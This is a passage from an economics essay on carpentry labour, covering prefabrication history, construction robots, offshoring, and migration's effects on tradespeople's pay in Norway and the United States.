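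The small pay gap between electricians and carpenters in May 2025 shows little sign of a data-centre premium. But national medians cover the whole of each trade, and the extra money on large sites often comes as overtime. At the median rate of about $30 an hour, an electrician earns $1,200 for a 40-hour week. With time and a half after 40 hours, a 60-hour week pays $2,100, which is 75% more at the same hourly rate. High weekly earnings on these sites are therefore weak evidence that electricians' skills have become more valuable, although they give electricians a good reason to leave house builders for this work.

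House building could suffer even if few carpenters leave it. Electricians have to run cables through a wall before anyone can cover it with plasterboard. If the electricians on a housing estate move to a data centre, the plasterboard crew and the finish carpenters have to wait, and some of them will lose work.

Americans started fewer houses during the boom, but data centres were probably not the main cause. Single-family housing starts had fallen by 7% over the past year, according to the Harvard Joint Center for Housing Studies' *Ten Takeaways from the 2026 State of the Nation's Housing* (2026), which gives several reasons why people were buying less. The monthly cost of a median-priced home had risen from $1,700 in early 2020 to about $3,100 at the end of 2025. Employers added only 116,000 jobs in 2025, down from 1.5 million in 2024, and household growth slowed for the third year running.

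The share of homes standing empty and for sale has risen since 2023. It should have fallen if data centres had taken so many workers that builders could not keep up with buyers. A national figure would not show a local shortage of electricians, which could still delay building near a large data-centre site.

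## Why prefabrication and robots have replaced only part of the work

Cotton mills cut jobs once cloth was so cheap that customers had all they wanted. House building never reached that stage, partly because machines have taken over much less of the work. Inventors, governments and investors have tried for more than a century to make houses in factories, and engineers have tried since the 1980s to bring robots to building sites. Factories now supply many of a house's parts, but carpenters still assemble most American houses on site.

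### Why building sites are hard for machines

In a car factory, each car comes to the robot, which repeats the same movements in the same place all day. On a building site, the house stays still and the workers move through it, so each screw goes in a different place. The ground and the plan differ from one job to the next, and each day's work changes the site.

Parts also rarely end up exactly where the drawings put them. Suppose a carpenter sets out a wall by measuring each of 20 studs from the one before, and is 1/16 inch out every time. If the errors all go the same way, the last stud is 1¼ inches out of place, and the edge of a plasterboard sheet will miss it. Random errors partly cancel, so the last stud would typically be out by √20 × 1/16, or about 0.28 inches. Careful carpenters avoid this by measuring every stud from the same end, but timber still bends as it dries and concrete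 floors still slope. A finish carpenter trims the back of a cabinet or packs a gap with a thin wedge. A robot that followed the drawing would not make these adjustments, so the cabinet would not fit the actual wall.

Limited space also makes robots hard to use on building sites. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that carpenters may work in cramped spaces. Factory robots usually work behind fences because a moving arm can injure people, and there's no room for a fence in a bathroom where a plumber and an electrician are also working.

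Managers tried to write carpentry down as instructions long before anyone tried to build a robot for it. From 1895 the engineer Sanford Thompson secretly timed building workers with stopwatches hidden in a thick notebook, according to *With Our Hands*. In *Concrete Costs* (1912), Thompson and Frederick Winslow Taylor, the founder of scientific management, divided the work of making wooden concrete forms at a bench into 59 motions, some lasting only a second or two. They allowed no time for rests or delays. They meant to cover the rest of building too, but Taylor died in 1915 and the series stopped. Forms were a sensible place to start because making them is repetitive. William Haber concluded in 1930 that building as a whole varied too much for such measurements to be reliable.

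### Polanyi's paradox and Moravec's paradox

The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. Autor later called the problem this creates for automation Polanyi's paradox, because a programmer can't write instructions for a skill that nobody can fully explain. In carpentry, such skills include judging how much to plane off a sticking door or whether a board is likely to twist. John Frey, who edited the moulders' union journal, had made a similar point earlier, when he told an inquiry into Taylor's methods that craftsmanship was mainly "something stored up in the mind of the worker", and manual dexterity a smaller part of it.

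Moravec's paradox is named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1988 that it was easier to make a computer play draughts well than to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Schaal gives the usual explanation, that sight, balance and grip have evolved for far longer than mathematics, and that people don't notice how difficult they are because nearly everyone has them. In carpentry, the paradox applies to tasks such as carrying a door over loose timber, finding a dropped screw, or holding a board steady while fixing it.

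Moravec's and Polanyi's paradoxes have different consequences for pay. A labourer on the first day of work already has most of the abilities that Moravec described, so the difficulty of copying them protects jobs without making anyone's skill scarce. The judgement that Polanyi described takes years to acquire and can support higher pay. Schaal's scores fit this, because tasks that need more tacit knowledge tend to belong to better-paid occupations. A robot with good hands and poor judgement would therefore threaten labourers first. Software that could tell a novice from a photograph where to plane a sticking door would do more to reduce the extra pay that experts earn.

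Machines that learn from examples avoid part of Polanyi's paradox because nobody has to put the rules into words. But someone still has to record enough examples, and a film of a carpenter planing a door doesn't show how hard the carpenter pressed.

### Factory houses from Edison to Katerra

In the 1900s Thomas Edison proposed pouring concrete into iron moulds to cast a whole house, including the stairs and bath, in a few hours. Each house would sell for about $1,200. The moulds had more than 2,300 pieces, and a builder needed about $175,000 of equipment before pouring the first house. If $200 from each sale went towards the equipment, the builder would have to sell 875 houses to pay for it. In 1917 Charles Ingersoll, a watch manufacturer, paid for eleven houses in Union, New Jersey, and the idea went little further.

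During the same decades Sears, a mail-order retailer, sold about 70,000 houses as kits. The delivery included precut timber, doors, flooring, nails, paint and printed instructions (Scruggs, 2026, *Can prefab housing make a comeback?*). Sears offered nearly 450 designs and left the assembly to the buyer or a local carpenter, so it needed no moulds and could vary the houses cheaply.

Later schemes tried to do more of the work in the factory. In the 1940s the architects Walter Gropius and Konrad Wachsmann designed a system of wooden panels that locked together with metal connectors. Their company equipped a Californian factory to make 10,000 houses a year but sold fewer than 200. The Lustron Corporation of Ohio borrowed $37.5 million from the government to make houses of enamelled steel. It had completed about 2,500 when it failed in 1950, so the government had lent around $15,000 per house,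 more than each one sold for.

In 1968 Congress set a target of 26 million new or renovated homes within ten years. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), under the former car executive George Romney, responded in 1969 with Operation Breakthrough, a programme to show that factories could supply them. Rupnik, Smith and Schmetterer, in *HUD's Past, Present, and Future Role in Accelerating U.S. Offsite Construction*, describe how HUD invited proposals from hundreds of companies, including Boeing and General Electric, and chose 25 to build on nine sites. They count nearly 4,000 prototype homes, while HUD counts 22 producers and a little over 2,900 prototypes. In the next phase HUD aimed for 25,000 subsidised homes and had finished 18,000 by March 1976. Prototypes and later homes together came to less than 0.1% of Congress's target.

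President Nixon suspended federal housing subsidies in early 1973, and then the oil crisis and a recession cut private orders. Most of the companies had gone bankrupt by the end of the decade. GAO's *Operation Breakthrough* (1976), an assessment by Congress's auditors, blames the fall in the market and the loss of subsidies, but also finds that some of the building systems had little potential to save money. Rupnik and his colleagues, who run a consultancy on factory building, judge the programme more kindly because it identified promising systems and produced a better way of approving them. But neither better approval rules nor a few more years of subsidy would have rescued a system that cost as much as ordinary building.

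Mobile homes did far better in the same years with much less official attention. American factories delivered 579,900 of them in 1973, which Rupnik and colleagues estimate was about one in four new homes. They were small and cheap, and they left the factory nearly finished, so they needed almost no carpentry on site.

Katerra, a California company founded in 2015, had more money than any earlier scheme. Its co-founder Michael Marks, who had run the electronics manufacturer Flextronics, planned for the company to handle every stage of a building, from design to construction, with parts from its own factories. According to Construction Dive, Katerra had raised more than $200 million by 2017, and in January 2018 the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank led an $865 million funding round. Investors valued the company at more than $4 billion in early 2019. Esler (2021), in *Manufactured building firm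 Katerra enters Chapter 11*, describes Katerra's new 577,000-square-foot plant in Tracy, California, which had automated lines for walls, floor trusses and roof trusses.

Katerra filed for bankruptcy in June 2021 after spending more than $2 billion. It sold its assets in Tracy for $21.25 million and a factory in Spokane, Washington, for $50 million, together less than 4% of what it had spent.

ENR's *Katerra Files for Bankruptcy, Seeks to Reorganize US Operations* reports that Katerra blamed its bankruptcy on the pandemic, the collapse of a lender, and its failure to obtain bonding, which guarantees a client that the contractor will finish the job. These came too late to be the main causes, because Katerra had already closed its Phoenix factory and pulled out of about half a dozen projects in the second half of 2019.

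*A History of Failed Dreams*, by the historian Andrew Rabeneck, traces Katerra's trouble to its first plan, which was to buy building products in bulk and sell them to contractors. Architects wanted products they already knew, so Katerra bought architecture and contracting firms and began competing with the others. Developers were also reluctant to give up their usual subcontractors. The architect Ken Lowney told Construction Dive that factories had often tried to make clients choose from a few standard flats and that nobody ever stuck to them. Tom Hardiman of the Modular Building Institute told Pro Builder that Katerra had not fully understood how differently each state treats factory building. People gave these explanations after the collapse, when reasons are easy to find, but several of them had worked with prefabricated buildings for years.

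### The parts that moved to the factory

Attempts to make whole houses in factories repeatedly failed, but factories made a growing share of the ordinary house. Rabeneck, citing a 1998 book, puts manufactured products at over 60% of a building's value.

The roof truss, a triangle of small timbers that spans the width of a house, is probably the change that mattered most to carpenters. In the 1950s American inventors developed toothed steel plates that a press could drive into the joints, which made trusses cheap to produce. For a house 24 feet wide and 40 feet long, a carpenter spacing rafters every 16 inches cuts 31 pairs, with an angle at each end of every rafter. With trusses every 24 inches, a crane lifts 21 finished trusses and the crew nails them down without cutting any angles. Most new American houses now have roof trusses.

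Roof cutting was one of the skills the Massachusetts union asked applicants about in 1946, so the truss removed some of the trade's hardest work and left carpenters with the lifting and nailing. The pre-hung door similarly took the skill out of a smaller task. In Autor and Thompson's terms, both removed expert work, and that tends to lower pay. Factory cabinets are a mixed case, because carpenters still do the difficult fitting.

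The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, found that site-built American houses increasingly rely on prefabricated components, which has cut costs and improved quality somewhat, according to Pro Builder's *Study*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects these components to reduce the need for carpenters on new structures, but it still forecasts slight growth in carpentry jobs because it also expects more building. Prefabrication can therefore take work from carpenters for years without reducing their number, if customers order enough new buildings.

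*With Our Hands*, written in the 1980s, described carpenters turning "from fabricator to installer" and reported a forecast that the old craft would survive only in costly custom houses and renovation. The description is still largely accurate, but the forecasters seem to have expected much more of the house to arrive finished, which hasn't happened. According to an Urban Institute analysis cited by the National Association of Realtors, builders put up 97% of new American single-family houses on site, and the factory-built share fell from 5% to 3% over two decades.

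### Sweden's factory houses

Sweden is the standard example of widespread prefabrication. About 84% of its detached houses use prefabricated timber elements, compared with at most 5% in the United States, Britain and Australia, according to Global Construction Review's *Why Sweden beats the world hands down on prefab housing*.

These percentages exaggerate the difference. Swedish factories often make wall panels and floors that a crew assembles on site, while the American figure excludes houses that combine factory trusses with site-built walls. Australia is also in the 5% group, but Wood Central's *Sweden Perfected Factory Housing. Now Australia is Finding its Own Way* (2026) describes it as industrialising house building with prefabricated elements.

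Rupnik and colleagues date Sweden's lead in prefabrication to the 1930s, when the government paid for research on wooden factory houses and lent money to modernise the timber industry. In 1950 a national building code replaced many local ones. Between 1965 and 1974 Sweden, a country of about eight million people, built a million homes, about half of them using some factory construction. Helena Lidelöw, quoted in Offsite Builder's *The Nordic Track*, credits consistent codes and contracts, and says the Swedes got the idea of prefabrication from the United States.

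It's less clear that prefabrication has made Swedish houses cheaper. In *Should US homebuilders emulate Sweden?*, the construction analyst Brian Potter, a former Katerra engineer, found little evidence in Swedish statistics that it had raised productivity or cut costs for single-family houses, and somewhat better evidence for blocks of flats. Rupnik and colleagues cite a 2024 Swedish study that found labour productivity about 10% higher among industrialised house builders than in construction overall.

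Both findings could be right. If labour is half the cost of building, a 10% gain in output per hour cuts the total by about 4.5%, and delivery costs could offset most of that saving. Firms that choose factory methods may also be better run, or build simpler houses, than those that don't. Swedish prefabrication shows that factories can make nearly all of a country's detached houses, but it is much weaker evidence that factory building would make American houses a lot cheaper.

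### Why whole houses stayed on site

Rabeneck argues that factory building succeeds only when a government guarantees a market for it. In western Europe after the Second World War, governments often controlled more than half of all construction, and concrete panel factories prospered. Most panel building there had disappeared by the 1980s, after the government programmes ended. HUD's planners also worried about demand, and HUD's *Operation Breakthrough Phase I* names the fragmented market as perhaps the most important constraint, since customers order houses one at a time or in small groups.

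An invented example shows why demand matters so much. Suppose a house costs $240,000 to build on site, half of it labour. Building it in a factory saves $45,000 of labour but adds $15,000 for delivery and cranes. The factory's premises, machines and managers cost $10 million a year, however many houses it makes.

| Houses made in the year | Fixed cost per house | Saving per house compared with site building |
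|---|---|---|
| 500 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| 333 | $30,000 | 0 |
| 250 | $40,000 | −$10,000 |

Uneven demand is a more serious problem for the factory than low demand. It is 4% cheaper than its competitors in a good year but loses money on every house in a bad one. American builders started about three quarters fewer single-family houses in 2011 than in 2005. Site builders get through a slump like that by not hiring carpenters, as they did after 2006, when the number of carpenters collapsed, but a factory owner still has to pay for the factory.

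Swedish figures support this distinction. Sweden finished only 6,624 dwellings in one- and two-dwelling buildings in 2024, according to Statistics Sweden's *Completed new construction, Conversion and demolition of multi-dwelling buildings 2024* (2025). If 84% used factory elements, that is about 5,600 homes. The United States completes around a million single-family houses a year, so its 3% comes to about 30,000, which is plenty for several efficient factories. But Swedish completions of these houses also fell by 46% that year, so Swedish firms have faced sharp swings too, and uneven demand can't be the whole explanation.

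Demand for variety further reduces the market for each factory. According to the writer Austin Vernon, American mass builders after the Second World War cut the cost of building houses on site by 20 to 30% by using precut timber and giving each worker a narrow job. Their methods lost ground when buyers wanted houses that differed from their neighbours'. These builders got the benefits of repetition without a factory, and a factory would probably have lost the same buyers.

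Transport limits what a factory can finish. A finished room is mostly empty space, and a lorry wider than eight and a half feet needs a special permit on American roads. Trusses and wall panels stack flat, so one lorry can carry far more of a house. This fits the record, as flat components spread widely and finished rooms did not. Mobile homes avoided the problem by being narrow and having wheels.

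Building codes get too much blame for the limited use of prefabrication. American localities interpret their rules differently, which makes it expensive to sell one design in many places. But by 1974, 35 states had programmes for approving factory-built buildings, and little changed. Britain adopted performance-based rules, which let builders use any method that meets a required result, about a decade before Sweden did. Prefabrication stayed marginal in England but did well in Scotland, which also had such rules and built more in timber.

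Mobile homes are the clearest test of whether local building codes held back factory-built housing. A single national code set by Congress replaced local building rules for these homes in 1976. Factories still delivered fewer of them in 1998 (373,000) than in 1973, and the industry has lost market share since then. Rupnik and colleagues attribute this partly to buyers' difficulty in getting ordinary mortgages and partly to a shortage of land where local zoning allows such homes. Land-use rules therefore seem to have hurt mobile homes, the only factory-built houses Americans bought in large numbers, more than building codes did.

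The usual problem for companies that made houses in factories was that ordinary builders, who also used factory-made trusses and doors, could put up a house for about the same price. Technical difficulty mattered least, since Lustron, the Breakthrough companies and Katerra all made parts that fitted together.

### Robots that do one task

Japanese contractors made the first serious attempt to bring robots to building sites. In 1983 Shimizu, one of the largest, introduced a machine that sprayed fireproof coating on steel beams. Over the next decade Japanese firms developed well over a hundred kinds of robot, including machines for smoothing concrete floors, lifting ceiling panels and painting outside walls. Workers had to carry each robot between floors, set it up and finish the corners it couldn't reach, and this often used up the time the robot saved. Most never got beyond trials, and interest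 faded after Japan's property boom ended.

Shimizu also tried turning the building site into a factory. On a 20-storey bank in Nagoya in the early 1990s, it covered the top of the building with a roofed platform that climbed as each floor was completed, while machines underneath lifted and welded the steel. The company reported using about 30% less labour, but it used the system on only a couple of buildings. The cost of such a platform can be spread over the many identical floors of a tall tower, which a house doesn't have.

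More recent machines have mostly stayed with a single task. The speeds in the table come from their makers.

| Machine | Task | Speed | Work left to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM, a bricklaying robot | Lays bricks along straight walls | 800–1,200 bricks a day in 2015, compared with about 500 for a bricklayer | Loading bricks, tidying mortar, building corners |
| Canvas's drywall-finishing robot | Sprays and sands the filler over plasterboard joints | About two days for a job that usually takes a week | Hanging and taping boards, driving the machine, finishing edges |
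| HP's SitePrint, a layout robot | Prints the floor plan on the concrete | Up to ten times as fast as marking by hand | Preparing the drawing, sweeping the floor, setting up a surveying instrument |

Doubling the speed of one task may not be enough to replace a skilled worker. The bricklaying robot SAM took over the repetitive lifting and placing, but it needed a bricklayer alongside to clean up the joints and make the judgements. Mortar stiffens when it stands and flows when someone works it, and a bricklayer can feel when a brick has settled. SAM may save money on a long factory wall, but on a house with many windows and corners it spends much of the day stopped.

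For much of the week that drywall finishing usually takes, the filler is drying and nobody is working on it. Using the robot to cut the job to two days therefore shortens the contractor's schedule more than it reduces the finishers' paid hours.

Layout printers are the closest real equivalent to the imaginary layout machine that allowed 200 more people to enter the trade. They let a less experienced worker mark out an office floor accurately. So far they mark only the floor, and somebody still has to decide what to do when a column stands three inches from where the drawing shows it.

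Makers seldom publish how many of these machines are in use, which suggests there are not many. Zimmerman (2026) reported in *Humanoids on the Jobsite* in July that most robots on building sites were still designed for one narrow task.

### Humanoids and the limits that have moved since 2024

The newest trials use humanoid robots, which can in principle switch between tasks, but so far these have mostly done inspection work. *Tilbury Douglas deploys humanoid robot on construction site* (Pattanaik, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the British contractor Tilbury Douglas put a robot called Douglas to work on a live site, where it walks round by itself, takes 360-degree photographs and compiles progress reports. CEA's *Tilbury Douglas trials humanoid robot on live construction site* gives the expected saving, none of it in carpentry, as about 40 hours a month, roughly a quarter of one full-time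 job.

In Japan, Shimizu's humanoid robot carried a camera across a site at 1.0 metre per second, a slow walking pace, along a route that people had set in advance (Southeast Asia Construction, 2026). Shimizu is also training robot arms to paint by having them imitate workers.

Research has moved furthest on imitation. Syracuse University's *Civil and Environmental Engineering Research Team Develops Humanoid Robot* describes a system that watched skilled construction workers and then reproduced 30 tasks they had demonstrated. This weakens Polanyi's paradox, because the workers didn't have to explain what they were doing. The robot can do these tasks, but to compete with a carpenter it would have to do them quickly, hundreds of times in a row, on materials that vary.

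Smaller robots have become cheaper, but larger machines remain expensive. Douglas weighs about 32 kilograms and costs about as much as a small van, according to Bricks & Bytes' *The Industry That Needs Humanoid Robots Most Is the Hardest One*. In 2025 the Californian company RIC Robotics announced Zyrex, a 20-foot robot for carpentry, welding and lifting, which it planned to lease for just under $20,000 a month, with human controllers running it at first. A carpenter on median pay earns about $5,000 a month, so Zyrex would have to replace about four carpenters to cover its lease, or somewhat fewer once the other costs of employing them are counted, and the firm would still need an operator. Digital Watch's *Autonomous construction robot Zyrex set for 2026 debut* gives early 2026 as the target for a working prototype.

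Robots have made less progress on the limits that Moravec described. Electrical Contractor's *Are Humanoid Robots the Future of Construction?* lists small tools, ladders, scaffolding and uneven ground among the things humanoids still have to master. Carpenters deal with these every day. The article adds that developers are working on letting humanoids move freely around a site without fences. Since 2024, robots have become much better at getting around a site and at learning a movement from a person, but they still can't do a carpenter's ordinary day of work.

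### Why renovation is harder than new building

The same magazine predicts that humanoids will be most useful on tall buildings and on estates of many similar houses. Renovation is less suited to them because old houses seldom have accurate drawings, their walls are rarely square, and any rot or wiring inside the walls stays hidden until someone opens them up. The owners may also be living in the house during the work.

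Even a machine that works perfectly can be slower than a carpenter on small jobs. Suppose a layout robot takes an hour to unload and set up, then works four times as fast as a carpenter. It saves time only on jobs that would take the carpenter more than an hour and 20 minutes. Marking out an office floor takes a carpenter a day or more, but marking one new partition in a bedroom takes perhaps a quarter of an hour. A faster robot would hardly help, because even one that finished the marking instantly would save time only on jobs that take a carpenter more than an hour.

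Factories have made more progress with old houses than robots have. A worker can now measure a crooked kitchen with a laser, and a computer-controlled saw can cut a worktop to match the wall. Someone still has to carry the worktop in and fix it, but the carpenter has much less trimming to do. Much of the skill in such a job used to lie in fitting a straight worktop to a crooked room, and this method removes some of the need for it.

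## Cheap labour, migration and the supply of trained workers

Forecasters who worried about cheap labour expected lower-paid workers to replace skilled ones, either by doing the work in poorer countries or by moving to where the houses are. Carpenters have faced almost none of the competition from abroad that factory workers have, because jobs such as fixing a worktop must be done on site. But they have faced a good deal of competition from migrants.

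### Work that can't go abroad

The economist Alan Blinder, in *Offshoring* (2006), warned that rich countries would lose many service jobs to poorer ones, as they had already lost factory jobs. He argued that a job was safe, whatever skill it required, if nobody could deliver the result electronically from far away without losing quality. In a passage that The American Prospect quoted, he wrote that janitors and crane operators were probably safe and that accountants and computer programmers were not.

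A year later, for *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?* (2007), Blinder and a research assistant scored 817 American occupations on how easily they could be moved abroad. They treated a job as virtually impossible to move if the worker had to be at a particular place in the United States. For the rest, they asked whether the worker had to be near colleagues or equipment and, if so, whether the whole workplace had to stay in the country. A factory worker has to be near the machines, but the entire factory can move to China, so Blinder gave a standard factory job 68 points out of 100, compared with 100 for programmers.

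Most carpentry can't be moved abroad because it has to be done on site, as when a staircase needs repair. Furniture makers don't have this protection, and they lost much of their work to imports. Blinder classed 533 occupations, with 92.6 million workers or about 71% of the total, as impossible to move abroad. He estimated that employers could move between 22 and 29% of American jobs within a decade or two, but expected them to move far fewer.

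Blinder admitted that these scores are personal judgements. He had wanted a mechanical method, but an earlier one, based on each occupation's geographic concentration, had rated lawyers as 96% tradable and data-entry clerks as only 7%. Personal judgement seems reliable enough for carpenters.

Matthew Crawford, who had worked as an electrician and run a motorcycle repair shop, made the point more bluntly in *Shop Class as Soulcraft* (The New Atlantis, 2006). He wrote that if you need a deck built, "the Chinese are of no help", because they are in China. He complained that commentators grouped the building trades with factory work as "blue collar" and then announced the end of both. As evidence that the trades were doing well, he cited reports of labour shortages in construction. This was poor evidence because the housing boom was about to end. Between 2006 and 2010, 44% of full-time carpentry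 jobs disappeared, though none moved to China.

Carpentry is hard to move abroad, but that hasn't made it much better paid. In slides for a 2007 talk, published by the Chicago Fed, Blinder predicted that over the next thirty years pay would lag in the jobs that were easiest to move, such as programming, compared with jobs like carpentry. The number of programmers fell by 41% between 2008 and 2018, though some had probably moved into software jobs with other titles. But carpenters' median pay rose by only about 4% after inflation between 2006 and 2025.

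Blinder also noted that no occupation is immune to indirect effects. People who lose factory jobs to imports may look for work on building sites, which adds to the supply of carpenters. Foreign workers who move to the country where the houses are being built also add to the supply.

### Norwegian trades with and without a licence

The effect of migrants on pay is hard to measure because migrants go where jobs are plentiful, so they can seem to raise wages. Norway's certification rules offered a way round this problem. An electrician there needs an official certificate, and most foreigners have to pass tests to get one. Carpenters and painters from Sweden or Poland faced no such barrier.

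Bratsberg and Raaum (2012), in *Immigration and Wages*, followed the pay of native building workers from 1998 to 2005, using payroll records for at least 174,000 of them each year. Migrants' share of building workers rose from 8% in 1999 to 11% in 2005. It doubled in carpentry firms and rose by half in painting firms, but hardly changed in the licensed trades, electrical work and plumbing. All four trades went through the same building boom, so Bratsberg and Raaum could use pay in the licensed trades to estimate what carpenters and painters would have earned without the increase in migrants.

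Bratsberg and Raaum found no clear effect of migration on native workers' pay when they compared averages. When they followed individuals, they found that a 10% rise in the number of migrants lowered native workers' pay by about 0.6%. The averages did not show this because the worst-paid native workers were leaving the trades that migrants entered. Average pay among native painters seemed to grow by 3.7% a year, but by only 2.7% once Bratsberg and Raaum left out the people who had quit.

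An effect of 0.6% sounds trivial, but carpentry had a large inflow. Their estimate amounts to this:

change in log pay ≈ −0.72 × change in ln(1 + migrants ÷ natives)

If the share of migrants in a trade rises from 8% to 16%, native workers' earnings fall by about 6% relative to earnings in a trade with no newcomers.

To check whether carpenters were falling behind for some other reason, Bratsberg and Raaum looked at people with the same trade diplomas who worked outside construction, for example in property management, and found no sign of the effect among them. Training alone gave little protection. Carpenters, painters, plumbers and electricians all earn their diplomas through two years of school and two years of apprenticeship, but qualified carpenters and painters still lost ground, while licensing rules kept untested competitors away from electricians.

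Some natives did much worse than the pay figures show. Of the natives who had worked in construction before 2001, 27% had left by 2005. Half of those who left had another job, but about 36% were receiving welfare benefits. People were more likely to move onto benefits in trades with a higher share of migrants, although Bratsberg and Raaum could not prove that migration was the reason. Migrants who had arrived earlier lost about as much pay as natives with similar schooling. Householders gained because prices rose more slowly in the trades that migrants joined.

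### What deportations did to American building

If migrants only competed with native workers, deporting them should help the natives. Howard, Wang and Zhang (2024) tested this in *Cracking Down, Pricing Up* using Secure Communities, an American programme that sent the fingerprints of people arrested by local police to the immigration authorities. Every county joined, at different dates between late 2008 and January 2013, and the government had removed about 306,000 people by September 2013. Howard and his colleagues compared counties that had joined with similar ones that had not joined yet.

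The table gives their estimates for an average county of about half a million people, in the third year after it joined. "Foreign-born" here means immigrants with little schooling, the usual stand-in for undocumented workers because surveys don't ask about legal status.

| Construction jobs | Foreign-born workers | US-born workers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labourers, painters, roofers, drywall installers, carpenters | −950 | +530 | −420 |
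| Electricians, plumbers, supervisors and others | −360 | −950 | −1,300 |

US-born workers filled a little over half of the lost jobs in the upper row, so the two groups were partly substitutes there. But in the lower row, US-born workers lost more jobs than migrants did. Howard and colleagues think this happened because a shortage of people to frame houses also leaves less work for electricians and plumbers. Suppose a builder has enough framers for 20 houses a year and each house takes 100 hours of wiring. If a quarter of the framers leave and nobody replaces them, the builder completes five fewer houses a year and the electricians lose 500 hours of work.

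Builders put up fewer houses. Over four years, the average county permitted about 2,580 fewer homes, which is more than it normally permitted in a year. By the end of that period, new houses of the same size and type cost about 18% more.

The size of these effects is hard to believe, though their direction and the link between trades are more convincing. The estimates imply that the counties in the employment sample lost about 425,000 low-schooled foreign-born building workers, which is more people than the programme removed from all occupations. Only about one in ten such people works in construction. Howard and colleagues suggest that many others went home or changed jobs, and some may have stopped answering a government survey. The figures for US-born workers are also imprecise, and their overall decline is statistically clear only in the first year.

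The Norwegian and American findings are more compatible than they seem. Bratsberg and Raaum found that a carpenter's pay falls when more people offer to do the same tasks. Their method assumes that migrant carpenters don't affect electricians. If cheaper carpentry led to more building and so raised electricians' pay, part of the pay gap between the trades came from electricians' gains rather than carpenters' losses.

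Newcomers compete with a craftsperson when they can do the same tasks and no rule keeps them out. They help when they do the work that comes before or after the craftsperson's, and when customers order more building as a result. On the same site, an expert carpenter who sets out walls for a crew of migrant framers gets more done because of them, while an average framer has to match their price.

### Unions, employers and migrants

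Construction workers in the United States earned far more than other production workers in the early 1970s, but had lost most of that lead by 1995. Even people who agree that the decline of the unions was a major cause disagree about the role migrants played.

According to an account in Phenomenal World, the Vietnam War drew young men out of the labour market during a boom in the late 1960s, and building unions won large raises. In 1969 the heads of companies such as US Steel and General Electric, which paid for many new factories, formed a group to resist rising construction costs. It later became part of the Business Roundtable, which helped defeat pro-union bills in Congress in 1975 and 1977. Meanwhile, building shifted to southern states where unions were weak. Union membership among construction workers fell from over 40% in the early 1970s to 27.5% by 1983 and 12 or 13% by 2021.

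Non-union contractors, who call their model the open shop or merit shop, relied more on novices than union contractors did. *With Our Hands* describes a union crew of 25 carpenters with at most four or five apprentices, and an open-shop crew with a handful of experts and many novices. Stephen Tocco, who spoke for the non-union employers in Massachusetts, defended this as sensible management and said nobody needed to be a brain surgeon to frame a wall.

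An example with invented wages shows why open-shop crews saved contractors money. A union crew of 20 trained carpenters at $20 an hour and five apprentices at $10 costs $450 an hour. An open-shop crew of five experts at $22 and 20 novices at $9 costs $290, or 64 cents for each union dollar, close to the 65 cents that the Bureau of Labor Statistics found in practice. The economist Steven Allen estimated that union workers were up to 38% more productive. Even with a 38% gap, the open-shop crew would do the same work for about 11% less. Others thought Allen's data, from the early 1970s, were out of date and the real gap smaller, which would make the open-shop saving larger.

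Under this arrangement, experts kept good pay but average carpenters lost it. The arrangement also required a steady supply of people willing to work for low pay. The sociologist Ruth Milkman, in *Immigrant Labor and the New Precariat* (2020), argues that the hiring of migrants was a consequence of the decline, because employers first cut pay and broke the unions, many US-born workers then left, and contractors hired migrants to fill their jobs.

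The dates mostly support Milkman. Union membership had already dropped by a third by 1983, and migrants became a large part of American building crews mainly in the 1990s and 2000s. Migrants could also be organised. Mexican drywall hangers in southern California went on strike in 1992 and won a union contract. In Norway, Finseraas found that building workers exposed to migration after the European Union expanded in 2004 lost ground in the labour market, but that the exposure had no effect on union membership.

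Migration may still have held pay down later, for instance in the housing boom of 2000 to 2006, when the supply of carpenters grew faster than demand. Migrants' legal position probably lowered pay further. Cal Soto, who works for a network of day labourers, told Phenomenal World that employers can pay an undocumented worker less because the worker is afraid to complain. A 1978 law had also made it easier for contractors to treat employees as independent businesses and so avoid payroll taxes and insurance. Conservative estimates suggest that payroll fraud affects 12 to 20% of the American construction workforce.

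The main association of non-union contractors has backed politicians who promised to reduce illegal immigration, although its members depend on undocumented workers more than most builders do. Norway set minimum pay rates for the whole construction industry. According to the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Labour Migration to Norway*, this raised pay for the lowest earners, but there were signs that migration still held back workers further up the pay scale.

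### Vacancies, retirement and enforcement

Today the complaint is that there are too few workers. In 2025 Germany had about 209,000 vacancies in craft occupations and about 139,000 unemployed craft workers, according to KOFA, a centre that studies the country's labour shortages. KOFA put the number of jobs that nobody could fill at 97,000, which is more than the difference of 70,000 because an unemployed optician, for example, can't take a roofing job.

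Even in a weak economy this gap fell by only 9.5% in a year, compared with 24.1% for all occupations. The vacancy figure is uncertain, because firms register only 30 to 60% of their vacancies and researchers estimate the rest from those. But a counting error is unlikely to explain why 35 craft occupations have had shortages for at least ten years.

The shortage is largest among electricians, at about 16,000 workers. Roof carpentry has been short of workers every year since at least 2017, but in the group that covers joinery, furniture and interior fitting, the gap is smaller than in 2016 and firms have signed fewer apprentices. The difference between these two groups matches the American one between carpenters and woodworkers, although the German joinery group also includes people who fit interiors on site.

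Young people's lack of interest explains less of this than employers often suggest. New craft apprenticeships in Germany fell from about 151,000 in 2011 to 133,000 in 2025, and firms had almost 22,000 unfilled places. But about 22,000 applicants were still looking for a place, so many applicants and places didn't match. The number of young people seeking an apprenticeship had risen by 8.4% since 2016 in the trades with lasting shortages, and had fallen by almost 5% in trades with no shortage.

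The United States needs new carpenters far more to replace those who retire than to fill added jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' projection for 2035 implies only about 3,500 extra carpentry jobs a year, while about 22,000 carpenters retire each year if a career lasts 40 years. If four in ten apprentices drop out, the trade needs about 43,000 beginners a year, twelve times the number of added jobs. The number needed is probably higher, since many carpenters leave well before retirement.

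Immigration enforcement became much stricter in 2025. By one estimate, a quarter of American construction workers were undocumented, and WorkRise, a research network on jobs, named Texas and California as the states most at risk of labour shortages. Dismal Science's *The Workers Missing From America's Housing Crisis* (2025) quotes Jorge Gonzales of the Urban Institute, who warned that raids on building sites would also keep away people who could work legally but feared being stopped for how they looked.

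This may help explain why carpenters' median pay jumped in the household survey for 2025 but not in the survey of employers. If low-paid migrants left the trade, or stopped answering the household survey, the median would rise even if nobody got a raise. House building was also weak that year, so enforcement can't explain the whole drop in jobs.

### Whether a shortage is only low pay

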